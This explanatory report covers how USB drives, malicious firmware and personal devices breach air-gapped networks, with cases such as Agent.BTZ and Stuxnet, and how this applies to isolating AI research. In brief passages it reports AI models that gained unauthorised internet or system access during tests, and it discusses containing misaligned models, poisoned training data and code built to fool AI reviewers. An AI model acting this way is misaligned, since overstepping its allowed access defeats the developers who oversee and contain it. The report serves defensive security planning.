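# Personal devices and removable media as a way into isolated AI research environments

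## What is an isolated AI research environment, and what still crosses its boundary?

An isolated AI research environment is a set of computers on which people train, test or study AI models behind an air gap, meaning that the computers have no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. The environment also includes the rooms and rules that maintain this separation. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of industrial plants have long kept some of their computers behind air gaps. AI developers came to the idea late and have so far adopted only parts of it.

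An air gap blocks only network traffic. Training data and software still have to get in, results have to get out, and staff come and go with their phones. The devices people carry across the gap, from USB drives to smartwatches, are a large part of an attacker's remaining options.

### Air-gapped and merely offline

*Securing Intelligence*, a 2026 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report by Viggh and Tsagaratos, describes air-gapped AI as AI that runs on networks disconnected from the outside world, and recommends it for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. In the strict sense, an air-gapped network has no cable or radio link to anything outside it. A machine that someone could put on the internet by changing a setting is not air-gapped.

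The air gap surrounds a network, which can be large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI developers who expect attacks by the strongest states. It specifies an air-gapped network that may span several sites connected by encrypted links. This stretches the term somewhat, since a long-distance link runs through places that the developer does not control. The draft lists as an open question whether such links can withstand a state attacker at all.

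Many systems that people describe as isolated still have a path to the outside, which rules keep closed. Such a system usually sits behind a firewall, which is equipment or software that controls what traffic may pass. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called "airgap" an "underspecified term" and preferred flexible network isolation, meaning that AI systems work while separated from untrusted networks, including the internet. OpenAI preferred this approach because managing computing infrastructure requires access to it.

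Isolation that relies on network rules can fail if the rules are wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration inside another organisation's test environment. That kind of error cannot bridge an air gap, because there is no connection to misconfigure and somebody would have to plug something in.

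Firewalls and similar controls are still worth having, and good ones are layered. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, after its own incident in July 2026, it rebuilt its research network so that one compromised program or service would not by itself open a route to the internet. Layers make an accidental opening less likely, but the path still exists and could be opened.

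### Two reasons to isolate AI work

The older reason for isolation is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. OpenAI described weights as sequences of numbers in one or more files, which someone has to decrypt and load before the model can do anything. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of the task force behind the SL5 draft, argued that the lost investment is the smaller part of the damage. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

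Thieves also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These can speed up a rival's research or help a saboteur choose a target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, points out that an insight is generally spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the memories of staff, rather than stored as one digital object. Some insights can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study counts 44 attack vectors in nine categories and concludes that cyber controls alone are not enough. An air gap protects weights better than it protects insights, because a developer can keep a weights file in one building, but the people who understand how the model works leave that building every day.

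The newer reason for isolation is to contain the model. Developers test whether their models can break into computers, and they train models by letting them act, often with nobody watching each step. Internet access helps developers teach a model to browse, but it also gives a capable model with the wrong aims a chance to affect systems beyond the developer's control. OpenAI made this argument for removing internet access, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). Thiergart proposed treating such models as a new kind of insider, and acknowledged that no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, though strong containment could delay its escape.

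Thiergart and colleagues judge that defences against hostile states and defences against misaligned models overlap substantially. That seems right for walls, cables and locked doors, but devices pose a different risk in each case. A thief uses a device to carry data out deliberately, whereas a model under test needs a connection, which someone may supply without meaning any harm. For example, a technician might put a laptop on the wrong network, or a researcher might turn on a phone's hotspot to fetch a missing file. For the same reason, an announcement that a developer has cut internet access from training is mainly relevant to containment, and readers can infer little from it about whether an employee could copy the weights onto a disk.

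### Most frontier work still runs on connected systems

Most work on the most capable models is not air-gapped, and commercial models would be hard to isolate this way. OpenAI argued in 2024 that nearly all the benefit of model weights comes from using them online. Customers send requests over the internet to the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on research infrastructure to develop the next model. The company contrasted model weights with the master keys behind website security certificates and with cryptocurrency "cold wallets", both of which can stay offline.

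In 2026, OpenAI began training all its frontier models without live internet access, having paused its most advanced training for eleven days after a model got online. The models now search a stored copy of the web instead. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI cannot yet seal the environment completely, because running and monitoring its tests still depends on a few outside connections. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations on 9 October, according to both Constantin and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

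The most recent full account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), three nested barriers surround the model during research: a sandbox that limits what it can access, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Once employees start using the model for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this step a significant change in risk.

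So the strictest regime that OpenAI has described covers one stage of a model's life, and even that stage relies on network controls. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights in less guarded places, on their own work machines and laptops, but expected the practice to become less common. Security may well have tightened since. A fully air-gapped setting for frontier research is still a plan, and the SL5 task force wants developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029. Evidence on how air gaps fail comes mostly from governments and industrial plants, which have used them for longer.

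### What still has to cross

Even if a developer builds the air-gapped version, the research inside still needs material from outside. Datasets have to come in. So does a stored copy of the web if models are to practise searching, and that copy has to be replaced when it goes out of date. Programmers rely on thousands of software packages that other people write and update. Operating systems and the firmware in chips, disks and network cards need security fixes. Results, charts, logs and papers go out, and eventually so do the weights if the developer means to sell the model. Disks and processors fail in large numbers at data-centre scale, so replacement parts go in, failed parts come out, and technicians bring diagnostic tools.

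These supply routes are weak points even on connected networks. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the July incident, OpenAI's models got out through an internal service that brought in software packages. Behind an air gap, that service would have nothing to fetch from, and someone would have to carry the packages in on a disk. Some sites bring in part of what they need through a data diode, hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction, but new hardware, such as a power supply, still has to be carried in.

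Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a staging area physically separate from internal systems until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the screening flags. This covers training data, test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. For outbound data, the draft calls for a physical cap on how much data per second can leave the inner enclosures where the weights sit. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility of splitting a training run between sites that synchronise once a day by carrying disks back and forth. They label the idea speculative, but it shows how stricter network limits make the work more dependent on removable media.

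Carried devices and media also matter more once the network is gone because attackers lose their easier options. An intruder can send deceptive emails to a connected company or try stolen passwords from another continent, so a doctored USB drive is an unusual choice. If the company is isolated, the remaining routes are media, devices, people, tampered hardware, and covert channels, which send data through something not meant for communication, such as sound or stray radio emission. Isolation also tends to delay security fixes, because each one has to be brought in by hand. As a result, the software that malware on a drive reaches may be older than the software on an ordinary office computer.

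### The people who carry things

Researchers are the most obvious carriers because they have legitimate reasons to move files, know which files matter, and own personal devices such as phones, watches and earbuds. A personal device is a portable electronic device that belongs to a staff member and that the employer does not manage.

Technicians handle the disks that hold the weights, though they may know nothing about AI. In 2024, OpenAI said that technicians and the cloud provider's engineers should have no access to weights, and that it expected data centres to forbid data-bearing devices from entering or leaving. Vendors bring their own laptops and test equipment, which their employer depends on for its work. Cleaners have no computer accounts, but they may spend hours in the rooms when nobody else is there. Visitors, such as auditors and fire inspectors, come rarely and know the rules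 least. The SL5 draft requires anyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors, to have a cleared escort at all times, and requires the site to log what they do.

An insider is a person with authorised access who causes a breach, on purpose or by mistake. Accidental breaches deserve as much attention as deliberate ones, because a rule written only to stop spies will not cover the researcher who charges a phone from a workstation.

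### Three things a device can do

A carried device can bring in something harmful. The classic case is malicious software on a USB drive. AI work adds a risk that a virus scanner can't rule out, because the data itself can be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues worry about training data that plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and about code written to fool the AI systems that review it. They concede that reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem.

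A device can also take data out, such as a file copied to a disk, a photograph of a screen taken with a phone, or a conversation recorded on a watch. Copying a file requires access to a machine, but anyone in the room with a phone or watch can photograph a screen or record a conversation, even if the USB ports are locked.

Finally, a device can open a live link. A phone has its own radios and internet connection, and once it is connected to an isolated computer, or within wireless range of one with a working radio, the air gap is gone for as long as the link lasts. This is the most serious risk for containment because traffic can flow both ways in real time. One phone can pose all three risks, but each needs a different defence: screening for what comes in, searches and copying limits for what goes out, and a ban on radios for live links.

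How much data a thief has to carry out depends on the target. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. A modern 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, or 64 characters when written in hexadecimal. An insight that fits in ten lines of code, at sixty characters a line, takes up 600 bytes. The table compares how long each would take to copy over a link capped at one megabit per second (a figure chosen for illustration) and onto a portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second.

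| Target | Size | Over the capped link | Onto the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 1 terabyte | about 93 days | about 17 minutes |
| Insight, ten lines of code | 600 bytes | about 5 milliseconds | effectively instant |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | about a quarter of a millisecond | effectively instant |

The cap protects the weights file well, as long as nobody can attach a drive. It doesn't protect the insight or the key, either of which would fit on a scrap of paper. A stolen key is useless without the encrypted file it opens, but an air-gapped site that ships large transfers on encrypted disks will have such files in transit, on disks that can go missing. One remedy is to keep the key where nobody can reach it. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights stay encrypted until they are on the processor that runs them, and that only particular processors be able to decrypt them.

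## How does a USB drive carry malware across an air gap?

Malware usually crosses an air gap on a USB drive that an employee carries over for some ordinary reason, without knowing the drive is infected. The attacker may be in another country and needs only a drive that people plug into an internet-connected computer and later into an isolated one.

Much of the public knowledge about these attacks comes from a report by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which compared the 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, some on the isolated machines and usually others on a machine outside. ESET calls a framework "connected" when an infected internet computer relays data between the attacker and the isolated side, and "offline" when a person on site does this by hand. Most of the 17 were connected.

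### The round trip

A connected attack starts on an office computer that may have nothing secret on it. Where ESET could establish how attackers got in, they had used the same methods as ordinary criminals: emails with malicious attachments or links, and worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine or drive to the next. The attacker needs to reach a computer whose user also moves files to the isolated network. In Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks*, ESET recommends keeping email off that computer, which blocks a common way in. Cutting the computer off from the internet is harder, because an AI developer needs some online machine to fetch software and data.

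The malware on the connected computer then waits for someone to plug in a drive and copies onto it the code meant for the isolated side. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led ESET's security intelligence team, gave the example of an administrator who downloads an installer onto an infected computer, copies it to a USB drive, and installs it on one air-gapped machine after another. The attacker is counting on nobody examining the drive on the way. At secure sites, staff scan, log and approve media at a transfer station, but a scan catches only what the scanner can recognise.

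Once the drive is plugged into an isolated machine, the malware still has to run. That takes a working USB port and either a software flaw or a person who opens a malicious file. ESET regards removing or disabling the ports as the best protection, but suggests that organisations that can't do without them keep ports working only on the machines that need them. Several of the techniques in the study also fail if the machine blocks programs stored on removable drives from running.

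Once malware is running on an isolated machine, it can collect information from it. According to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*, the frameworks recorded computer and user names, listed folders and running programs, took screenshots at intervals and searched for particular files. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* describes how one of them, Ramsay, gathered Word documents, PDFs and ZIP archives in a hidden folder. The attacker can get only what the infected machine can read, so a site can limit the loss by giving any machine with a working USB port access to very little.

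At an AI developer, such documents may contain algorithmic insights. Weights are harder to steal this way because the file would not fit on most of the drives people use to move documents, and malware that split it over many trips would need months of luck to get all of it out.

The files leave when someone takes the drive back to the infected office computer, where the malware collects them and sends them over the internet. A defender can prevent this by banning any drive that has been inside the isolated network from connected machines. Write-once discs have much the same effect, since malware on the isolated side cannot add anything to a finished disc. The isolated network could still be infected and sabotaged, but the malware could not use the incoming media to get stolen files out. Research results have to go out, so the site would need separate outgoing media and somebody to check what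 is on them.

Investigators have not seen every step of this process in every case. When ESET examined Ramsay, it could not identify the part of the malware that took data out, or determine how the operators retrieved it.

### How the code comes to run

A malicious file on a drive does nothing until the computer executes it. This happens when a person opens the file or when a flaw in the computer's software lets it run without any action by the user.

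The best-known flaw of the automatic kind involved Windows shortcuts, the small files that point to other files. Windows reads a shortcut to display its icon, and the flaw let a malicious shortcut run code at that moment, so viewing the drive's contents was enough to trigger it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used this flaw. In the decade before ESET's study, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts.

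An attacker with a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, can get into a fully updated machine this way. Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading that many of the 17 frameworks instead used flaws for which a patch already existed. Such flaws last longer on isolated networks because patches arrive late. Up-to-date machines would force the attacker to find or buy a zero-day, or to use a less efficient technique.

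The less efficient technique is to get a person to open something. Attackers have put decoy documents on drives and hidden malware inside genuine software installers. Some versions of Ramsay attached copies of themselves to every program file they found on removable drives and shared folders. Colleagues sharing those programs would eventually carry one to an isolated machine and run it there. Patches are little help against this because the user starts the program. Banning programs from running off removable drives is more useful, as is checking that an installer still has its maker's valid digital signature.

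ESET treats separately the case where a person on site runs the malware on purpose, which Dorais-Joncas called "the James Bond scenario". The operator plugs in the drive, lets the malware copy the wanted files onto it, and leaves with it. This type of malware isn't designed to survive a restart, because it has to work only once. Warning staff about suspicious files doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the operator already knows the file is malware.

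The line between automatic and user-triggered execution is unclear for AutoRun, a Windows feature that reads instructions on a drive about what to open. SecurityWeek lists AutoRun abuse as automated execution. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a conference talk on the same research, classes it as user-triggered, presumably because in the cases they had in mind someone still had to open the drive or choose from a menu. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz did the analysis, so their classification seems the better guide.

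ESET's most quoted figure is that over 75% of the frameworks, or at least 13 of the 17, used malicious shortcuts or AutoRun files. The share that ran automatically could be a good deal lower. A malicious shortcut can exploit a flaw to run without a click, but it can also be disguised as a folder that the user has to click. The figure also includes frameworks that used such files only to spread from one isolated machine to another.

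Malicious shortcuts that need a click to run have since become more common. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 21,098 malicious shortcut samples in 2023 and 68,392 in 2024. Those totals cover malware that arrives by any route, including email, so they are little help in estimating how many drives carry it. Attackers apparently still find it worthwhile to rely on a user's click.

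### One-way theft and two-way command

About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files the malware should look for. Once it was on the isolated machine, they could not update it or request other files.

The other frameworks could also send commands to the isolated machine. Malware on the connected computer writes commands onto the drive, the malware on the isolated machine reads them when the drive is next plugged in, and the results are carried out on the drive. ESET found that most of these frameworks offered only a few commands, such as stealing files whose names match a pattern or running a program stored on the drive. Being able to run a program lets the attacker do nearly anything, because they can put a new one on the drive each time.

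Two-way command is most useful to an attacker who does not know the target well, because the first trip can bring back a list of files and the next can fetch the interesting ones. But it is slow, with about fifty exchanges a year if the drive makes the round trip once a week, and the attacker loses the channel whenever the employee goes on holiday or buys a new drive. An attacker who has already read the developer's internal documents on the connected side may know which files to take, and so need only one-way theft.

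Attackers still use the two-way method. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that begins with a malicious Windows shortcut. Later tools use removable media to infect air-gapped machines and to carry commands and stolen data between them and connected machines. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) links the campaign to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers controlled the connected machines through Zoho WorkDrive, a commercial cloud storage service. Traffic to such a service is hard to distinguish from normal office traffic.

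### Seventeen frameworks in fifteen years

ESET's researchers classed malware as air-gap malware only if it sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, whether the channel runs both ways or only outwards. They report lively internal arguments about this definition. The team gathered the cases that more than ten organisations had made public over the years, and did some analysis of its own to fill gaps. Three of the 17 cases appear only in Vault 7, a leak of documents about CIA hacking tools, and ESET had no samples of those to examine.

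All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, used USB drives to move data across the gap, and were used for espionage. ESET attributes every one to an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced group, often working for a state, that stays inside its targets' systems for a long time. Four of the frameworks became known in the first half of 2020.

Some of these frameworks went unnoticed for years. The oldest known sample of USBStealer dates from 2005, but it was first publicly described in 2014. Most frameworks became inactive soon after they were exposed, probably because their operators stopped using them, though SecurityWeek notes that security software on the isolated machines may instead have been too out of date to detect them. ESET cautions that some of the activity periods are approximate. Delays continued after the study. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets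 systems in Europe* (2024) describes tools that the company had detected at an embassy as early as 2019.

The study's strongest result is that all the malware it examined used USB drives. Its definition would also have included malware that used sound or radio emissions, but ESET found only alleged sightings of such covert channels, and no publicly documented and analysed case. ESET concluded that defenders should deal with USB drives before spending money on more exotic threats, which is surely right for most organisations.

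The result may still partly reflect how researchers find malware. Security companies learn about new threats largely from reports that their software sends back to them, and software on an isolated network can't send any. A USB framework also has a component on connected machines, where reporting does work, and its drives pass through other people's computers. An attack that never touched a connected machine would be much less likely to be counted. ESET acknowledges this limitation.

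ESET's finding that every framework was for spying is weaker, because it follows partly from its definition. ESET would have left out a program that crossed the gap on a drive and destroyed data without reporting back, because it had no channel to the attacker. The study also doesn't cover people who copy files onto a drive without using malware.

The 17 successes cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the drives that attackers altered never reached an isolated machine, or how many isolated networks stayed clean because a scanner or a locked port blocked the malware. An AI developer therefore cannot use them to estimate the yearly chance of such a breach.

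ESET found no framework built for Linux, which large training clusters generally run, but this is only partly reassuring for AI developers. Researchers and administrators may well reach the cluster from Windows machines. The frameworks' makers also presumably chose Windows because the governments they were spying on used it, so a state that wanted something from a Linux cluster would have reason to build for Linux.

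### Devices that pose as keyboards

The attacks described so far put malicious files on a drive. A USB device can also attack through what it reports itself to be.

When someone plugs in a USB device, it reports its type and abilities, and the computer loads the matching software without authenticating the report. *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (2015) traces this weakness to an assumption that hardware is trustworthy, or at worst faulty, and to a preference for convenience, since people expect a keyboard to work as soon as they plug it in. As a result, the operating system cannot tell which device the user intended to connect. Requiring approval for each new keyboard would also be awkward, because on many machines the user would need a keyboard to give it. *USBSnoop* (2025) still described the relationship between computers and USB devices as "Trust by Default".

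One USB device may present several functions to a computer at once, as a headset with volume buttons legitimately does. Caudill (2014) explains that a USB drive that also acts as a keyboard complies fully with the USB specification, so the attack abuses a feature and there is no single bug to fix.

A USB drive contains a small controller chip that runs its own software, called firmware. The idea of using this firmware to attack computers became widely known in 2014, when Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of the German company SRLabs presented BadUSB and showed that they could reprogram the firmware on ordinary drives. An altered drive could act as a keyboard and enter commands with all the rights of the logged-in user, or act as a network card and redirect the computer's traffic.

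Malicious USB firmware gets round several of the defences an isolated site might use against malicious files. A scanner can read the files on a drive but not its firmware. Nohl complained in VARinsights (2014) that security staff could scan a drive, delete some files and hand it back as clean without having touched the malicious part. A rule against running programs from removable drives does not help by itself either, because the commands appear to be typed by the user. Cleaning up is also difficult. Reinstalling the operating system is the standard remedy for stubborn malware, but SRLabs pointed out that the installation drive might be infected too, as might a webcam or other USB part inside the computer.

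A USB device posing as a keyboard normally types without feedback from the screen, so a locked session or an unexpected window can make the attack fail. The attacker also can't use it to get data out of an air-gapped machine unless it can store files or has a radio.

Other USB devices can carry malware too. SRLabs (2015) listed hubs, memory-card adapters, disk adapters, webcams and input devices such as keyboards and mice as vulnerable, and demonstrated an Android phone that acted as a USB network card. Charging a phone from a workstation is therefore risky even if its owner never copies a file, because the phone may already carry malware and the charging cable usually carries data as well as power.

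The same reasoning applies to cables and chargers. A normal cable is passive, but a plug has room for a chip that the computer recognises as a keyboard, and companies sell such cables to security testers. Many laptops now charge through a port that also carries data, so a tampered charger could do the same. Users cannot identify a tampered cable or charger by looking at it. Charging through a cable with no data wires removes the risk, provided staff can be sure which cable they have.

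A USB device on the same hub as the real keyboard can also eavesdrop on it. *USBSnoop* describes a device that poses as a mouse and sends a stream of tiny movements. Each key the user presses delays that stream slightly, and an attacker can reconstruct what the user typed from the delays. If the machine is isolated, the attacker would still have to get the reconstructed text out.

Degen, in *BadUSB isn't always BadUSB*, doubts that many incidents reported as BadUSB involved a reprogrammed drive. Programmable fake keyboards shaped like USB drives had been on sale for years before 2014, and an attacker who plans to hand the victim an unfamiliar device can buy one. Reprogramming makes more sense when the attack has to come from the victim's own drive. None of the execution methods that ESET describes for the 17 frameworks involves a fake keyboard. Reprogramming works, but the public evidence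 for its use against air-gapped networks is limited compared with the evidence for malicious files.

Researchers have proposed ways to detect such devices. *USBCaptchaIn* (2018), a design for industrial control systems, treats a storage device as malicious if it identifies itself as a keyboard. It assumes that physical keyboards and mice are trustworthy, so it would not protect against a keyboard that someone tampered with before delivery. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) studies whether typing rhythm can reveal injected keystrokes, since a machine does not naturally type like a person. An attacker can imitate the user's rhythm, as an earlier attack called Malboard did. A site that issues its own keyboards, cables and chargers, and allows no others, relies less on this kind of detection.

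### Media that arrive already altered

Issuing equipment centrally moves the problem to the supplier. A drive can already have malware on it when it is sold, and a vendor can send a disk containing a genuine installer that was infected before it was copied. Neither route requires an infected computer at the site. Criminals have also tried to hack American firms by mailing them malicious USB drives, according to an FBI warning reported by CNN and cited in *QUACK!*.

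A USB drive of unknown origin became official equipment at a regional headquarters of Japan's army in Itami. The army published its inquiry into the infected drive in September 2026. 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*, reports that a staff member had brought it in against the rules, and that the headquarters registered it as its own property during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, and never ran the virus check that the rules required at each use. The infection was discovered only in February 2025, after someone noticed that a computer had become slow, according to TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (2026).

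The harm seems to have been small. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself, and found no theft or spread to other systems. Nikkei reported in June that the virus was Chinese, but the ministry has not confirmed this. 埼玉新聞's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み* reports that the person who brought the drive in did not know it was infected, and that the army could not establish where it came from. The army now intends to record the source of every drive, which will help with tracing, but the check that staff skipped would probably have caught malware this old.

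The Nikkei report prompted Mie Prefecture, a regional government, to check more than 10,000 of its own work drives. It found malware on 47, just under one in 200, and all of it was old and inactive, according to 林 (2026), in *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*. The check would not have revealed altered firmware, and the rate at an AI developer could be quite different. At a similar rate, a site that admitted a thousand drives a year could expect up to five carrying malware.

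Most such infections are unrelated to espionage. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026) described a worm that had been spreading on USB drives since February 2026. In November, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* described the return of a worm whose infrastructure the police had seized in 2019. Worms like these can reach an isolated network by accident. They cannot send data out without internet access, but they can still disrupt the machines they infect, and their presence shows that a drive got in without an effective check.

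To tamper with a particular order, a targeted attacker would need to know which supplier the site uses and when the goods will arrive. A developer can make this harder by buying ordinary stock through varied channels and keeping the final destination off the order. A signature check can reveal changes made to an installer after its maker signed it, but not tampering before that. Most buyers have no practical way to check the firmware inside a drive or cable.

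## Which isolated networks have been breached this way?

Malware that people carried in by hand reached the US military's classified networks in 2008 and damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The evidence is strongest for these two cases. In most others, researchers found malware built to cross an air gap, often on computers just outside the isolated network, but could not show what had happened inside it.

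### Agent.BTZ on US military networks

Agent.BTZ was a worm that copied itself from USB drives to computers, and from those computers to any other drive that people plugged in. Before anyone noticed it on American military computers, it had circulated on the internet for months and had appeared on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) is based on interviews with about two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the worm on SIPRNet, which carries classified material for the Defense and State departments. It had also infected JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence.

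The analysts noticed the worm because it kept trying to contact its operator for instructions. The NSA's director heard about the breach on the afternoon of Friday 24 October. By the next afternoon, his staff had written a program that answered the worm's signals with a shutdown command, and the program worked on a test server.

Cleaning up took much longer. Technicians had to take infected computers offline, clean them and reformat their disks. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) wrote that the effort took nearly 14 months, and blamed the military's disorganisation more than the worm. General Kevin Chilton, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and had no answer after more than a month.

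These networks may not have been strictly air-gapped. Nakashima described such networks as typically air-gapped, while Shachtman wrote that both had very thin connections to the public internet. The worm did not need those connections to get in, but they make it more likely that something got out.

In the official account, *Defending a New Domain* (2010), Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that the Agent.btz infection began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He later said in a talk that the person had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one (*Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*). Nakashima's sources thought the drive had probably picked up the worm at an internet café in Afghanistan, the country with the most infections. Kaspersky's *Agent.btz* repeated a story that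 spies had left the drive in a car park for someone to find, but did not vouch for it because the company had heard several other versions.

Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first infected one. In all of these accounts, the person who plugged in that drive did not know what was on it.

#### What the worm took

Lynn wrote that the worm had created a beachhead that made it possible to move data to servers under foreign control. The officials Nakashima interviewed said they had found no evidence that the worm ever made contact with its operator or delivered secret documents to anyone. But an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any had got out.

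Kaspersky found that when the worm could not send its data online, it saved details of the infected computer and a log of its own activity in a file on the USB drive, which could then carry them out of the network. The company estimated that tens of thousands of drives around the world held such files. A later espionage operation, Red October, had a tool that searched drives for them, so spies unconnected to the original worm could have obtained information about a classified computer. Although the files described computers and did not contain battle plans, they are a good reason not to reuse a drive outside an isolated network once it has been inside one, even after the malware is gone.

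#### Who made it

US officials suspected Russia's intelligence service almost from the start, and Russia called the accusation groundless. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming one. People who had worked on the clean-up were less sure. Agent.BTZ was a variant of SillyFDC, a worm that the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. Shachtman asked Lynn why a spy service would launch such a feeble attack. Lynn agreed it was not the most capable threat, but said the harm it had done despite this strengthened the case for a new strategy. Some of Nakashima's sources thought Russian organised crime could have written the worm, or that someone else had adapted Russian code.

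Technical evidence suggests that Agent.BTZ and Turla, a later espionage campaign, may have a common origin. Turla used the same log-file names and encryption key as Agent.BTZ. But analysts had published the key in 2008, so anyone could have copied it, and Kaspersky did not think the overlap proved a common origin. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published an attribution of Snake, a central part of Turla's toolset, to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. That attribution applies to Agent.BTZ only if the same people made both.

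In 2011 Kaspersky detected the worm on the computers of 63,021 users in 147 countries, and 38% of those users were in Russia. These counts don't show whom its author meant to target, because the worm spreads wherever infected drives are taken. A Russian-speaking author seems likely, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone aimed the worm at the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's ban on removable media

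In November 2008, U.S. Strategic Command banned USB drives and other flash media throughout the Defense Department. Nakashima called the ban the most controversial order of the operation. Many officers in the field relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after missions.

The command relaxed the ban about fifteen months later, on 12 February 2010. *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) describes the new conditions. Staff could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and only for essential missions. Commanders had to name someone to approve each use. Personal drives remained forbidden on every department computer, and staff needed permission to plug an official drive into a computer outside the department. The department would audit randomly chosen users and drives. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq would be the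 first to get kits of hardware and software that scanned and filtered a drive's contents.

U.S. Strategic Command's *Federal Times clarification* (2010) said the order was "not a repeal" and that strict limits remained, after some news coverage had treated it as the end of the ban. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the deputy commander, expected that some units would not go back to flash drives because people had found other ways to move their files.

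The ban probably helped, but nobody can say how much. New infections subsided in early 2009, a few months after the ban began, but by then the NSA was also shutting the worm down and technicians were cleaning the machines. Shachtman noted that turning off AutoRun would also have contained a worm of this type, with much less disruption for officers who needed their drives. The new defences did not prevent the huge leak from a classified network to WikiLeaks, which the government blamed on an army analyst.

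A ban on removable media would disrupt an isolated AI site more than it did the Pentagon, because much of the site's data and software has to arrive on such media. After imposing its ban, the Pentagon spent more than a year developing a safe way to use drives. A site that already has working transfer stations could block all other use of removable media on the day it finds an infection and continue its research.

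### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, a heavily protected underground complex where the centrifuges' control systems had no internet connection. The worm ruined about 2,000 of the centrifuges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, and analysts thought it delayed Iran's enrichment plans by up to a couple of years. Sabotage was the main purpose of this attack, although ESET writes that attacks on air-gapped networks are always for espionage, "perhaps with a side of sabotage".

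Researchers found the worm on computers around the world in 2010 and determined that it had been used against Iran's nuclear programme. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that the American and Israeli secret services developed it. Germany reportedly supplied technical details of the Siemens systems that ran the centrifuges. If the first version was introduced in 2007, as later reports say, the operation ran for about three years before it became public. It might have stayed secret longer if the worm had infected only Natanz.

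How Stuxnet got into the plant is much less certain. Journalists have published two main accounts, both involving the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD.

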